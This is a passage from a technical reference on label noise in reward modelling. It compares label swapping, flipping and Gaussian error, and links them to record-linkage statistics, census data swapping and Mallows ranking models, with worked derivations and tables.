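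The damage also depends heavily on which pairs trade labels. Each trade lowers the correlation by the squared difference between the two returns, divided by the sum of squared deviations from the mean (2,800 here). The correlation is 0.86 if C and D trade, but −0.29 if A and F do. If A trades with B, C with D and E with F, every label is wrong, yet the correlation is 0.79, far higher than after the single trade between B and E. A swap level therefore means little unless the researcher also states how the partners were chosen.

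### Why the average label shrinks towards the mean

The last column of the table shows each trajectory's average label when swap partners are chosen at random. Trajectory A, whose return is 0, is in a third of the possible swaps, and the other five returns average 36, so its average label is two thirds of 0 plus one third of 36, or 12. On average, swapping raises the low labels and lowers the high ones but keeps the trajectories in the same order.

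In general, let $y_i$ be the clean label of item i among n items, and let $m_{-i}$ be the mean of all the other clean labels. If every other item is an equally likely partner, the expected observed label is

$$E[\tilde y_i] = (1-q)\,y_i + q\,m_{-i}.$$

The mean of the others is $(n\bar y - y_i)/(n-1)$, where $\bar y$ is the mean of all the labels. Putting this in and collecting terms gives

$$E[\tilde y_i] = \lambda\,y_i + (1-\lambda)\,\bar y, \qquad \lambda = 1-\frac{qn}{n-1}.$$

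For the six trajectories, λ = 1 − (1/3)(6/5) = 0.6, which gives the last column. In a dataset of thousands, λ is almost exactly 1 − q. Swapping moves every expected label the same proportion of the way to the mean, so the expected labels keep their order as long as λ is positive. λ is negative only when q exceeds (n − 1)/n, which means nearly every item trades labels. At q = 1, λ is −1/(n − 1), because no item can keep its own label and an item with a high return must receive one of the others, which average slightly below the overall mean.

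The same factor applies to regression slopes. A least-squares slope is a weighted sum of the labels, with weights that depend only on the features, so the slope of return on any feature, averaged over all possible swaps, is exactly λ times the slope from clean labels. If clean returns rise by 2 for every extra metre a robot walks, the fitted rise at q = 0.3 is about 1.4.

Swapping leaves the spread of the labels unchanged, but noise replaces part of the signal. At q = 0.5 in a large dataset, the correlation between clean and observed labels is about 0.5, so the clean labels account for only about a quarter of the variance of the observed ones.

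Swapping labels distorts reward gaps less than flipping comparisons does. Flipping shrinks large gaps more than small ones, so the gaps are no longer additive. Swapping multiplies every expected gap by the same factor λ, so a robot with the higher average return still has the higher average, even if its returns vary a lot from run to run.

The above applies to a model trained with squared error, which learns to predict the average label among items it can't distinguish. A model trained with absolute error learns to predict the median instead. If those items share one clean return and q is below one half, most of their observed labels still equal that return, so the median doesn't change.

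### The older problem of mismatched records

Statisticians studied this kind of error long before anyone trained a reward model. It arises when an organisation merges two files about the same people or companies and has no shared identification number to match them by. *Linear Regression with Sparsely Permuted Data* (Slawski and Ben-David, 2017) gives the example of an economist who needs one agency's data on companies' fuel use and another's data on the goods they produce. The companies have to be matched by name and address, and because these contain spelling errors, some companies get another company's figures.

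Slawski and Ben-David describe the model that Neter and colleagues proposed for such errors in 1965. After the merge, record i has its own value with probability $q_{ii}$ and the value of another record j with probability $q_{ij}$.

Random swapping is the special case where $q_{ii} = 1-q$ and every other $q_{ij}$ equals $q/(n-1)$. These probabilities form a matrix like the transition matrix, but with a row and a column for each record instead of each label value. Each label ends up on exactly one record, so the columns sum to 1 as well as the rows.

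Like a transition matrix, this table treats each record separately, so it cannot represent the fact that a label gained by one record is lost by another. Slawski and Ben-David therefore treat the error as an unknown permutation, a reordering of the labels that moves at most k of them. Pairwise swaps are permutations, and so is the error that occurs when a spreadsheet column slips down by one row, which gives every record its neighbour's label without any two records exchanging labels.

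Neter and colleagues showed that ordinary least squares is generally biased on mismatched data. According to *Estimation in exponential family Regression based on linked data* (2020), mismatches have a strong potential for attenuation bias, meaning that slopes shrink towards zero. Mazumder and Wang (2021), in *Linear regression with partially mismatched data*, look for the original order by making one swap at a time.

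Ota and Imaizumi (2026), in *Finite-Sample Inference for Sparsely Permuted Linear Regression*, warn that even a few mismatches can distort estimates and invalidate their stated uncertainty. At first sight the shrinkage formula makes this look exaggerated, since 1% of random mismatches shrinks a slope by only 1%. But the shrinkage stays at 1% however large the dataset gets, while the margin of error keeps narrowing. With 10,000 records and a feature whose correlation with the clean label is 0.9, the standard error is about 0.5% of the slope. The shrinkage is then two standard errors, and a nominal 95% confidence interval misses the true slope about half the time. (This calculation is this reference's own.)

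The formula also assumes that every record is equally likely to be mismatched. *Relaxing the Assumption of Strongly Non-Informative Linkage Error in Secondary Regression Analysis* (2025) drops this assumption. In one simulation with 1,000 observations, the chance of a mismatch depends on the predictor. About 30% of the records are mismatched overall, but records with high labels are mismatched more often, so mismatched and correctly matched records have different label distributions.

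Label swapping preserves the order of trajectories by average label when all are equally likely to be mismatched, but it can change that order when some are mismatched more often than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the labels swapped among mismatched trajectories average 45. A trajectory worth 60 that gets a wrong label 80% of the time has an average label of 48. One worth 50 that gets a wrong label only 10% of the time averages 49.5, so it appears better. Swapping leaves the overall distribution of labels intact, but this doesn't guarantee that the trajectories stay in the right order.

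### What happens to rewards when the labels are returns

A reward model usually has to supply a reward for every step, while a return label gives only their total. Early and colleagues train theirs by adding up the predicted rewards along each trajectory and comparing the sum with the label. The question is what reward function such a model learns from swapped returns. (The derivation and its examples are again this reference's own.)

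Suppose every trajectory has T steps, with clean rewards $r_1, \dots, r_T$ that add up to the return G, and let $\bar G$ be the mean return in the dataset. The expected observed return is $\lambda G + (1-\lambda)\bar G$. Dividing the constant evenly among the steps gives

$$\lambda G + (1-\lambda)\bar G = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\lambda r_t + \frac{(1-\lambda)\bar G}{T}\right).$$

One reward function that fits the swapped labels on average is the clean one, shrunk by λ, plus a constant. With q = 0.3, 100 steps and a mean return of 20, each reward shrinks to 70% of its size and gains 0.06, which adds 6 points to the return. A model that can track time could instead add all 6 points at the first step and still predict the same returns.

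If all episodes have the same length, the constant does not change the ranking of behaviours, because every trajectory gains the same 6 points. The shrinkage also preserves the ranking, so the best behaviour under the learned rewards is also the best under the clean ones. However, as with flipped comparisons, the shrinkage gives any bonus or penalty of fixed size more weight relative to the reward.

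The constant starts to matter when the agent can influence how long an episode lasts. Suppose the trained agent can finish early, and has a choice between a quick route and a slow one:

| Behaviour | Steps | Clean return | Shrunk return (× 0.7) | Constant (0.06 per step) | Learned return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick route | 50 | 30 | 21 | 3 | 24 |
| Slow route | 200 | 25 | 17.5 | 12 | 29.5 |

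The slow route is worse by 5 points, but its total learned reward is 5.5 points higher. When the mean return is positive, swapping rewards the agent for every step it stays in the episode. When the mean return is negative, as in tasks that penalise time or energy use, the constant is also negative, so the agent gains by ending the episode early, perhaps by crashing.

Varying lengths in the training data cause a related problem. Swapping adds the same expected amount to each trajectory, whatever its length, but a model that sums per-step rewards may be able to add only a fixed amount per step. If the data contains equal numbers of trajectories with 50 and 150 steps, and each should gain 6 points, the best single constant by least squares is 0.048 per step. The short trajectories then gain 2.4 points and the long ones 7.2, so the model favours longer trajectories before any agent trains on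 it. A model that can recognise the start of an episode avoids this by adding all 6 points there.

The same reasoning applies to labels for parts of trajectories. *Reinforcement Learning from Bagged Reward* studies agents that receive a single reward for a partial sequence or a complete trajectory. If such sequences differ in length, swapping their labels again adds a constant to each sequence that is unrelated to its length.

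### Swapped returns in four navigation tasks

Early and colleagues used swapping to test reward models with memory. Their tasks are "non-Markovian", which means that the reward at a given moment depends on what happened earlier as well as on the current situation. In four of them, an agent moves around a square that contains a treasure zone:

- In Timer, each step in the zone costs 1 point up to step 50 and earns 1 point after that.
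- In Moving, the zone slides from side to side.
- In Key, the treasure is worth nothing until the agent has picked up a key.
- In Charger, the treasure pays more the longer the agent has spent in a charging zone.

The fifth task, Lunar Lander, asks a spacecraft to land, wait and take off again.

In the navigation tasks, the reward model's only input is the agent's position. The memoryless baseline scores each step separately, so it cannot detect whether the agent holds the key. The other three models contain an LSTM, a network that carries memory from one step to the next. The one that performs best overall also feeds the current position directly into the part that predicts the reward, which leaves the memory free to store information about the past. For each navigation task, the researchers generated 5,000 trajectories of 100 random moves, selected for a wide range of outcomes, and an oracle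 labeled them with exact returns.

With clean labels, memory made a large difference. These are mean squared errors over ten repeats:

| Task | Return error, memoryless | Return error, best model | Reward error, memoryless | Reward error, best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | 130.8 | 0.605 | 0.217 | 0.073 |
| Moving | 22.24 | 5.307 | 0.068 | 0.026 |
| Key | 7.764 | 0.391 | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| Charger | 7.783 | 0.125 | 0.025 | 0.001 |

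("Best model" here is the LSTM with the direct connection. On Key, a simpler LSTM predicted returns slightly better.)

For the noise test, Early and colleagues raised the swap level from 0 to 0.5, with three repeats, and left out Lunar Lander because its models take a long time to train. They chose swaps to preserve the marginal label distribution and to keep every trajectory's return within the range that the task produces. In Key, for example, no trajectory can earn less than 0, so adding a random number to each return would have created impossible negative returns.

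Errors rose with the swap level, more smoothly for returns than for per-step rewards. The model with the direct connection remained the most accurate in most cases. On seven of the eight measures (two for each task), it did better than the memoryless baseline did on clean labels until the swap level reached at least 0.3. The exception was the reward error in Timer, where the researchers say that the mix of positive and negative rewards makes the effect of noise especially unpredictable. Timer rewards were already hard to recover from clean returns. An LSTM without the direct connection predicted Timer returns far better than the memoryless baseline, with an error of 7.3, but its reward error of 0.263 was worse than the baseline's. Different behavior can produce the same Timer return. For example, the return is 0 if the agent never enters the zone, but also if it spends 20 steps there before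 the change and 20 after.

The threshold of 0.3 sounds like a property of the model, but it depends just as much on the baseline. If a reward model learned the expected observed returns exactly, its squared error on clean returns would be $(1-\lambda)^2$ times their variance. That is 9% of the variance at q = 0.3 and 25% at q = 0.5. Such a model would draw level with the baseline at q = 0.3 if the baseline missed 9% of the variance, and later if the baseline were worse. A weaker baseline would thus have made the same model look more robust. (This estimate is this reference's own. Real networks also make errors from limited data, which would bring the crossing point forward.)

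Squared error is also a harsh measure for this kind of noise, because it penalises shrinkage. In episodes of fixed length, halving the rewards and adding a constant doesn't change the best behaviour, yet it gives a squared error of a quarter of the variance. Early and colleagues report training agents only on reward models that learned from clean labels. Training agents on the noisy models as well would have shown how much of the added error matters for behaviour, but it would not have exposed the problem with episode length, since all four navigation tasks use episodes of exactly 100 steps. Lunar Lander, the task they left out, is the only one in which an episode can end early.

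Nor is the swap level the share of wrong labels. The researchers built the Key dataset so that half of its trajectories earn no reward, either because the agent never found the key or because it never reached the treasure afterwards. With random partners, about a quarter of the trades are then between two zeros and change nothing. At a swap level of 0.5, at most 37.5% of the labels are wrong. (The formula for λ still holds, since it counts these empty trades too.)

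Early and colleagues describe every part of the procedure except how they chose which trajectories swap labels with each other. Neither the paper nor its supplement gives the rule, and the guide to Early's code repository, *MIL-for-Non-Markovian-Reward-Modelling*, mentions only models "trained against datasets with swapped labels". Random pairing is the natural reading, and the estimates above assume it. This assumption matters, because pairing similar returns among the six trajectories would have made even a level of 0.5 mild.

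Early and colleagues take the results as evidence that their model should still work with imperfect human labels. The results support this for clerical errors, such as scores attached to the wrong recordings, but are weaker evidence about errors of judgement. Random swaps regularly give a failed run the score of a perfect one, which a person who watched the robot fail is unlikely to do. People are more likely to be slightly wrong, or wrong in a consistent direction. For example, Early and colleagues mention the tendency to judge an experience by its most intense moment and its end. A model can learn that kind of error as if it were part of the task, because the error depends on what happens in the trajectory. Swapped labels are unrelated to the trajectories they are attached to, so with enough data they average out to a constant.

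### Where the term "label swapping" comes from

Early and colleagues credit label swapping to Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, a study of image classifiers. That study uses the term for a different operation. Rolnick and colleagues kept every image with its correct label and added copies of the images with randomly drawn labels, without exchanging labels between images. In the "uniform" version, all classes were equally likely. In the "structured" version, some wrong classes were more likely than others, depending on the correct class.

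Their results were striking for the time:

| Dataset | Random labels added per clean label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, ten classes) | 10 | 85% |
| ImageNet (photographs, many classes) | 5 | 70% (correct class among the top five guesses) |

With 100 random labels for every clean one, only about 11 in 101 MNIST labels are correct, compared with 10 in 101 by chance. Rolnick and colleagues argue that a network can still learn from these labels because the random ones pull it in all directions and roughly cancel out, while the few extra correct ones all pull it the same way. Noise that favored particular wrong labels did about as much damage as uniform noise, except when the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the correct one.

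Redrawing a label from the dataset's own distribution has, on average, much the same effect on an item as swapping it. Either way, the item gets a label unrelated to it. Drawing uniformly from the classes matches that distribution only when all classes are equally common. In an unbalanced dataset, uniform drawing makes rare labels more frequent, which changes the marginal distribution that Early and colleagues wanted to keep.

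The larger difference is that Rolnick and colleagues never removed a correct label. Swapping at q = 0.5 leaves about 2,500 of 5,000 trajectories with their own label. Their method, with one random label added for each clean one, would keep all 5,000 correct labels. They found that losing correct labels harms learning more than adding wrong ones does, and that a network needs more clean labels as the noise rises. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, their network needed 2,000 clean labels when there were 10 random labels for each clean one, and 10,000 when there were 50.

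Their figures for class labels also don't apply to returns. A classifier only has to find the most common label for each kind of image, and the right digit can be the most common by a tiny margin. A reward model trained with squared error learns the average label. If someone added 100 returns drawn at random from the dataset for every clean one, the average labels would keep the trajectories in order, but a true gap of 50 points between two of them would shrink to about half a point.

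## How do swapping, flipping and added random error differ at the same error rate?

A swap level of 40% and a flip rate of 40% sound like the same amount of noise, but swapping does much less damage. Two items that trade labels end up with wrong ones only if their labels differed in the first place. A fair comparison therefore has to set each rule to cause the same amount of error and then look at what else it does to the data. (The derivations and worked numbers in this section are this reference's own, except where a source is named.)

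### Pass-or-fail labels

In a large dataset where a share π of the clean labels are positive, a researcher pairs items at random and swaps labels at level q. A positive label turns negative if the researcher selects the item (probability q) and its partner is negative (probability 1 − π). A negative label turns positive if the researcher selects the item and its partner is positive. The false-negative and false-positive rates are therefore

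$$\rho_- = q(1-\pi), \qquad \rho_+ = q\pi.$$

For any single label, then, swapping is class-conditional noise, but it changes equal numbers of labels in each direction. Positives that turn negative make up π × q(1 − π) of the dataset, and negatives that turn positive make up (1 − π) × qπ. The total share of labels that change is therefore 2qπ(1 − π), and the base rate is unchanged.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 recordings of robot landings, 100 of them good, and the swap level is 0.4. On average, 36 good landings lose their pass label and 36 bad ones gain one, so the dataset still has 100 passes. Only 7.2% of the labels are wrong, although 40% of the items took part in a swap. Flipping each label with probability 7.2% also produces 72 errors on average, but about 65 of them fall on bad landings because there are more of those. The number of passes rises to about 158, and the base rate rises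 from 10% to 15.8%.

At the same error rate, swapping weakens the signal more than flipping does. After swapping, 64% of good landings and 4% of bad ones are labelled as passes, so J, the difference between the two, is 0.6. After flipping, J is 0.856. Half of the swapping errors fall on the 100 good landings, the class with fewer examples for a model to learn from. At q = 1, swapping makes only 18% of the labels wrong, but the labels then carry practically no information about the landings, whereas flipping 18% of them would leave 64% of the signal.

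The two rules also differ in where they put the decision boundary. Flipping leaves it at one half. With swapping, a landing whose clean probability of a pass is p has an observed probability of qπ + (1 − q)p, which exceeds one half only if

$$p > \frac{0.5-q\pi}{1-q} = \frac{0.46}{0.6} \approx 0.77.$$

A landing that is 70% likely to be good has an observed pass probability of 67% after flipping and 46% after swapping, so a model trained on the swapped labels would fail it. Above a swap level of about 56%, the decision boundary exceeds 1 and the model would fail every landing.

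Both rules keep the landings in order, so a researcher who checks only the ranking will not notice the shifted boundary. Passing the top-scoring 10% of landings, instead of all those scoring above one half, avoids the problem. A researcher could still get the correct figure of 10% from the swapped dataset, but would get 15.8% from the flipped one.

### Choices between two clips

For comparisons, swapping and flipping are nearly equivalent. If the order of presentation is random, the first clip is better in half of the pairs, so π is one half and both error rates equal q/2. Swapping labels between pairs at level q therefore affects each label exactly as flipping at a rate of q/2 does. It also compresses reward gaps in the same way. At q = 0.2, no fitted gap can exceed 2.2, the ceiling for a flip rate of 10%.

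The equivalence depends on the random order of the answers in each pair. If a dataset always shows a new chatbot's answer first and an old chatbot's second, and the new one is better in 80% of pairs, swapping at q = 0.4 reverses 8% of the new chatbot's wins and 32% of the old one's.

The methods still differ in how their errors depend on one another. Flipping 20% of 10,000 choices typically moves the number of "first" labels about 40 away from 5,000, while swapping keeps it at exactly 5,000. That difference would hardly affect a reward model, but the dependence can matter a good deal in small groups. In GRPO, the training method that compares several answers to the same question, a group might contain eight wrong answers. Flipping each verdict independently with 10% probability gives at least one of them a pass 57% of the time, and training then reinforces a wrong answer. Swapping verdicts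 among the eight changes nothing, since they are all fails.

### Ratings and returns

For numeric labels, mean squared error is a better basis for comparison than the share of wrong labels, because adding random error to ratings makes nearly every label wrong, even if the errors are tiny. Two labels drawn at random from a dataset with variance σ² have a mean squared difference of 2σ², so swapping at level q has a mean squared error of 2qσ².

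Researchers commonly use two alternatives to swapping. One is to redraw a share r of the labels, either uniformly from the whole scale or from the ratings already in the dataset. The other is to add Gaussian error, a random amount from a bell curve centred on zero, to every label.

Metz and colleagues add truncated Gaussian error to their ratings, which run from 1 to 10. The error has a standard deviation of 10β, where β sets the noise level, and bounds of 1 and 10. As printed, their formula applies these bounds to the error itself, which would raise every rating by at least one point. The bounds make sense for the noisy rating, so the calculations below assume that it follows a Gaussian centered on the clean rating and truncated at 1 and 10.

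The table shows each rule applied to an invented dataset with equal numbers of clean ratings of 4, 6, 8 and 10. Each rule is set to give a mean squared error of 3. The slope is the change in the average observed rating for each one-point increase in the clean rating.

| Rule | Setting | Mean | Variance | Possible ratings | Slope | Errors on different items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | – | 7 | 5 | 4, 6, 8, 10 | 1 | – |
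| Swapping | q = 0.3 | 7, exactly | 5, exactly | 4, 6, 8, 10 | 0.70 | Add up to zero |
| Redrawing from the dataset's ratings | r = 0.3 | 7 | 5 | 4, 6, 8, 10 | 0.70 | Independent |
| Redrawing uniformly from 1 to 10 | r = 0.19 | 6.7 | 6.0 | Whole numbers from 1 to 10 | 0.81 | Independent |
| Gaussian error | Standard deviation 1.73 | 7 | 8 | Any number | 1 | Independent |
| Truncated Gaussian error | Standard deviation 1.88 before truncation | 6.5 | 5.0 | Any number from 1 to 10 | 0.72 | Independent |

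(For the independent rules, the means and variances are expected values.)

Plain Gaussian error is the only rule that leaves the slope at 1. The errors on each item average out to zero, so a model trained with squared error would learn the clean ratings if it had enough data. Under the other rules, it would learn compressed ratings however much data it had. Gaussian error also does slightly less damage on a small dataset, since the correlation between clean and observed ratings is 0.79, compared with 0.70 for swapping. However, it spreads the ratings more widely and pushes some of them outside the scale. In this example, that happens to about 17% of the ratings, including half of the clean 10s.

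Truncation removes the impossible ratings but introduces a bias, because a 10 can only go down. In the table's example, the 10s average 8.5 after truncated noise, while the 4s average 4.2. The slope and variance happen to be close to those of swapping, but swapping shrinks all gaps between ratings in the same proportion, while truncation mostly shrinks those near the ends of the scale. At β = 0.1, where the standard deviation is one point, the average gap between a clean 5 and a clean 6 stays at almost exactly 1, but the gap between a 9 and a 10 falls to 0.49. A reward model trained on such ratings would learn a smaller difference between good and excellent behaviour, which matters most late in training.

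Metz and colleagues used this noise to compare several types of feedback on simulated robots. As the noise increased, the correlation between the learned and true rewards fell more for ratings and comparisons than for descriptions, which attach a reward to a cluster of similar situations. For descriptions, the standard deviation of the noise is β times the range of the clusters' rewards, so the same β is the same fraction of the scale for ratings and descriptions. But the error may still differ in size relative to the differences between labels, because an error of a tenth of the scale is small if the labels are spread evenly along it and large if most of them are bunched together. Some of the apparent robustness of descriptions could come from this choice of units.

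Metz and colleagues also found that moderate noise sometimes improved the trained agent while making the learned rewards less accurate, especially when the feedback consisted of corrected behaviour. They suggest that noise makes the model rely less on pairs that are nearly equal. They call additive Gaussian noise a simple assumption and recommend fitting the noise to measurements of real people.

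The last column of the table matters most when a researcher splits the data. Redrawing from the dataset's own ratings matches swapping in every other column, but it corrupts each label separately, while a swap always corrupts two. If the researcher swaps labels before setting aside test data, some training labels will have been swapped with test labels, and the model will be tested against wrong answers. Swapping only within the training set avoids this.

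### What an unchanged histogram buys and what it hides

Early and colleagues chose swapping because it leaves the distribution of ratings unchanged, which also rules out some easy ways to pass a robustness test. With plain Gaussian error, a filter that discards out-of-range ratings, such as 11 or −2, would remove some of the worst errors and seem to make training robust. The filter would be useless against real raters, who can't enter an 11. Even a rating of 7.3 is recognizable as corrupted if the clean ratings are whole numbers.

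Because swapping leaves the histogram unchanged, it also rules out one explanation for a fall in performance. In the landing example, a model trained on flipped labels may do worse partly because it has learned that passes are more common than they are. Swapped labels keep the share of passes correct, but they still shift the decision boundary, so the researcher should measure ranking separately from pass-or-fail accuracy.

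However, many human errors change the histogram of ratings, and swapping can't reproduce them. A lenient judge raises the average rating and a harsh one lowers it. If one judge rates everything, the shift is fairly harmless because it doesn't change the ranking. But if a lenient judge who adds two points happens to rate most of the recordings of a robot that deserves an average of 5, that robot can overtake one that deserves a 6. Collecting more ratings from the same judges wouldn't fix the error.

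A judge who avoids the ends of the scale, giving terrible work a 5 and superb work an 8, reduces the variance of the ratings. Swapping also brings the average ratings of good and bad work closer together, but it doesn't reduce the variance. If the cautious judge's ratings are perfectly consistent, stretching the scale repairs them, whereas stretching swapped ratings would also stretch the noise.

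With pass-or-fail labels, swapping also fixes the ratio of the false-positive rate to the false-negative rate at π/(1 − π). If 30% of landings are good, a good landing is more than twice as likely to be failed as a bad one is to be passed. The judge from earlier sections has the opposite imbalance, passing 20% of bad landings and failing 10% of good ones, so no swap level can reproduce this judge's error rates. Good results on swapped labels are therefore weak evidence that a method can handle generous judges when good work is rare.

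### The same idea in official statistics

Statistical offices have long corrupted data by swapping, to protect the people it describes. Tore Dalenius and Steven Reiss proposed "data swapping" in a short conference paper in 1978 and published the full version, *Data-swapping: A Technique for Disclosure Control*, in 1982. Their method exchanges sensitive values between people's records while keeping the totals that researchers need.

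Dalenius and Reiss wanted swapping to preserve more than the histogram. Fienberg and McIntyre (2005), in *Data Swapping*, illustrate this with seven records that each contain three yes-or-no attributes. Only one record has "yes" for all three, so a full table would expose that person. Swapping the values of the first attribute within two pairs of records removes the unique record but leaves every table of two attributes unchanged. A linear regression of the first attribute on the other two would give the same coefficients before and after the swap, because it depends only on those tables. A model that relies on combinations of attributes could learn something different. The harm from a swap therefore depends on whether it preserves the relationships the model uses.

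Finding such swaps in a large dataset is difficult, and Dalenius and Reiss mostly avoided doing it. They argued that an office could safely publish two-way tables if enough different datasets would produce the same tables, because nobody could then work out one person's values. Fienberg and McIntyre admire how Dalenius and Reiss framed the problem but could not verify their theorems.

For the 1990 census, the US Census Bureau used a variant of swapping that exchanged households or individuals between census blocks only if they matched on certain characteristics. This kept each block's totals for those characteristics, but other relationships between people and places could weaken, much as swapping returns weakens the relationship between labels and behaviour. For the 2000 census, the Bureau made unusual records more likely to be swapped because they are the easiest to recognise, so the noise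 was no longer independent of the item.

In 1987, Brian Greenberg suggested rank swapping, a gentler way to swap numerical values in which each value can be exchanged only with one of similar rank. If the labels are spread evenly and partners must be within 10% of each other in rank, the mean squared error is roughly a fiftieth of that from random partners. This would suit robustness tests for small human errors, since it keeps the histogram unchanged and never gives a failed run the score of a perfect one.

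Swapping also tends to damage some statistics more than others. Boudreau's *Data Swapping Is Not the Panacea* shows that swapping biases census estimates and that the error in a table cell is proportional to the cell's size. Boudreau also compared swapping with the random rounding used in the Canadian census by calculating the swap rate that adds the same amount of noise.

In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce banned "noise infusion" from everything the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis publish. The order, which Desfontaines reproduces in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, makes coarsening (publishing less detail) the preferred method. Dwork (2026) objects in *An American privacy emergency* that the order forces the agencies back to techniques from the early 1970s. Data swapping is newer than that, so the ban presumably covers it too.

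*Post Randomisation for Statistical Disclosure Control* (Gouweleeuw, Kooiman and colleagues, 1998) describes a counterpart to flipping developed at the Dutch statistical office. The method changes each record independently, using a transition matrix that the office chooses and can publish. One of the paper's examples shows what flipping does to a rare category. A population has one female surgeon and 99 male ones, and the office changes each recorded gender with probability 10%. A female surgeon in the published data then has only an 8% chance of being the real one. This protects her privacy, but a model trained on the same data would learn about female surgeons mostly from records of men.

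In the invariant version of their method, Gouweleeuw and colleagues choose the matrix so that each category gains as many records as it loses, on average. For 100 passes and 900 fails, one such matrix changes 36% of the passes and 4% of the fails, the same rates as swapping at q = 0.4. Because the changes are independent, the number of passes averages 100 but typically differs from that by about 8. Gouweleeuw and colleagues point out that keeping the totals exactly fixed requires changes that depend on each other, as in data swapping.

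A test of the invariant method used the Dutch National Travel Survey, which had 167,923 records. Users wanted each person's postal code, and there were 3,555 different codes. Protecting the rarest codes meant changing them with probability 0.9, although only 13.4% of all codes were expected to change. It was feasible to preserve the totals for one variable at a time, but preserving them for every combination of the six protected variables would have required a matrix for 400 million categories. *On Invariant Post Randomization for Statistical Disclosure Control* (2014) adds that invariant methods keep certain estimates unbiased but increase their variance and distort other features of the data.

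Noise that preserves a variable's histogram exactly can still produce impossible combinations of values. Gouweleeuw and colleagues warn that changing gender and number of pregnancies separately can create men who have been pregnant, so an intruder could tell that the record was altered. In the travel survey, they prevented a similar contradiction by deleting the place of residence and deriving it again from the altered postal code. Swapped returns can't be repaired this way. In Early and colleagues' Key task, a swap can attach a high return to a trajectory that never reaches the treasure. That return is normal for the dataset but impossible for the trajectory, so a model that has learned the task could detect the error.

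## What happens when the swaps are made inside a ranking?

Random swaps can exchange the returns of any two trajectories, but someone who sorts recordings from best to worst is more likely to put two similar ones the wrong way round. Researchers imitate that mistake by exchanging neighbours in a ranking. (The derivations and worked numbers in this section are this reference's own, except where a source is named.)

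### One swap among five items

A ranking of n items settles the order of every pair, so it contains n(n − 1)/2 pairwise labels. Five items, ranked A, B, C, D, E from best to worst, give ten labels. Exchanging B and C makes only the label for that pair wrong, because no other item lies between them. Exchanging items that are farther apart makes more labels wrong. For example, exchanging A and E makes seven wrong.

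Flipping one of the ten labels at random also makes 10% of them wrong, but the result is often no longer a ranking. If the label for A and E is flipped, A is preferred to B, B to E, and E to A. This is a cycle, so no order of the three items fits all three labels. Six of the ten pairs are not neighbours in the ranking, and flipping any of them creates a cycle. With twelve items, 83% of single flips create one.

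A reward model can't fit a cycle. With those three labels alone, a Bradley–Terry model minimises its loss by giving A, B and E equal rewards, which leaves a loss of 0.69 per label. After a neighbour swap, the model can fit all ten labels arbitrarily closely, including the wrong one. A training loss that stays high may therefore be a sign of flipped pairs, but the loss won't reveal a swap inside a ranking.

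Errors inside a ranking also come in groups. If the true order is A, B, C and C ends up above A, then B must be below C or above A, so at least one more label is wrong. The 66 labels from a ranking of twelve items are therefore far from independent. If a researcher trains on some of them and tests on the rest, the same misplaced item will appear in both sets.

### The Mallows model

The usual noise model for whole rankings is the Mallows model, which dates from 1957. If d is the number of pairs that a ranking gets wrong, its probability is

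$$P(\text{ranking}) = \frac{\varphi^{d}}{Z}, \qquad 0<\varphi<1,$$

so every additional wrong pair multiplies the probability by φ. The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. It has a simple closed form, which *Non-Parametric Bayesian Inference for Partial Orders with Ties from Rank Data* (2024) gives as one reason for counting errors in pairs:

$$Z=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(1+\varphi+\dots+\varphi^{\,i-1}\right).$$

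For five items and φ = 0.224, Z is about 2.58. The correct ranking then has a probability of 39%, each of the four rankings with one neighbour swap has 9%, and one pair in ten is wrong on average. The errors fall mostly on close pairs, unlike those from random flipping at the same overall rate. The table also shows the reward gap that a Bradley–Terry model would infer from many noisy labels on each pair:

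| Places apart | Wrong, flipping | Wrong, Mallows | Inferred gap, flipping | Inferred gap, Mallows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 18.3% | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 10% | 7.1% | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 10% | 2.4% | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 10% | 0.7% | 2.2 | 4.9 |

If flips are a judge's only errors, every pair has the same inferred gap, and the labels no longer show that A is further from E than from B. Mallows noise keeps that information. Large displacements are rare under it, and *Sorting from Noisy Information* (2009) proves that the chance that an item lands at least i places from its true position shrinks geometrically as i grows.

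The two noise models are closely related. Suppose an annotator compares all ten pairs separately and gets each one wrong with probability ε, and a researcher keeps only the sets of answers that form a ranking. A ranking with d wrong pairs arises with probability $\varepsilon^d(1-\varepsilon)^{10-d}$, which is proportional to $(\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon))^d$. The kept rankings therefore follow a Mallows model with φ = ε/(1 − ε). At ε = 0.1, the researcher discards 45% of the sets, and the share of wrong pairs in the rest falls from 10% to 4.7%. All of the improvement is in pairs further apart, because pairs that are neighbours in the true ranking are still wrong 10% of the time.

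Repeatedly swapping neighbours in a ranking can also produce a Mallows distribution. *Mixing of general biased adjacent transposition chains* (Gheissari, Lee and Vigoda, 2025) studies a process that repeatedly picks two neighbouring items at random and puts them in the right order with some probability, and in the wrong order otherwise. If this probability is the same for every pair and above one half, the ranking settles into a Mallows distribution. If it is exactly one half, every order eventually becomes equally likely.

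Simply swapping random neighbours has no such pull towards the right order, so the noise level depends on when the researcher stops. The number of swaps is a poor measure of the noise because later swaps can undo earlier ones. After two swaps in a correct ranking of five items, the ranking is correct again a quarter of the time and has two wrong pairs otherwise. It never has exactly one wrong pair, which a Mallows model would allow.

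The choice of distance also affects how likely each error is. *Learning sparse mixtures of rankings from noisy information* (2018) describes a version of the model based on the Cayley distance, which counts exchanges of any two items, adjacent or not. In that version, exchanging A with E is as likely as exchanging A with B, although it puts seven times as many pairs in the wrong order.

In either version, "close" means close in rank. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) points out that the Mallows model does not depend on the items' underlying values. If five robots have returns of 60, 13, 12, 11 and 10, the model is as likely to exchange the top two as the bottom two, though a person would hardly ever confuse 60 with 13. A different model is needed if errors should become more likely as items get closer in value.

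### Neighbour swaps on the Hopper robot

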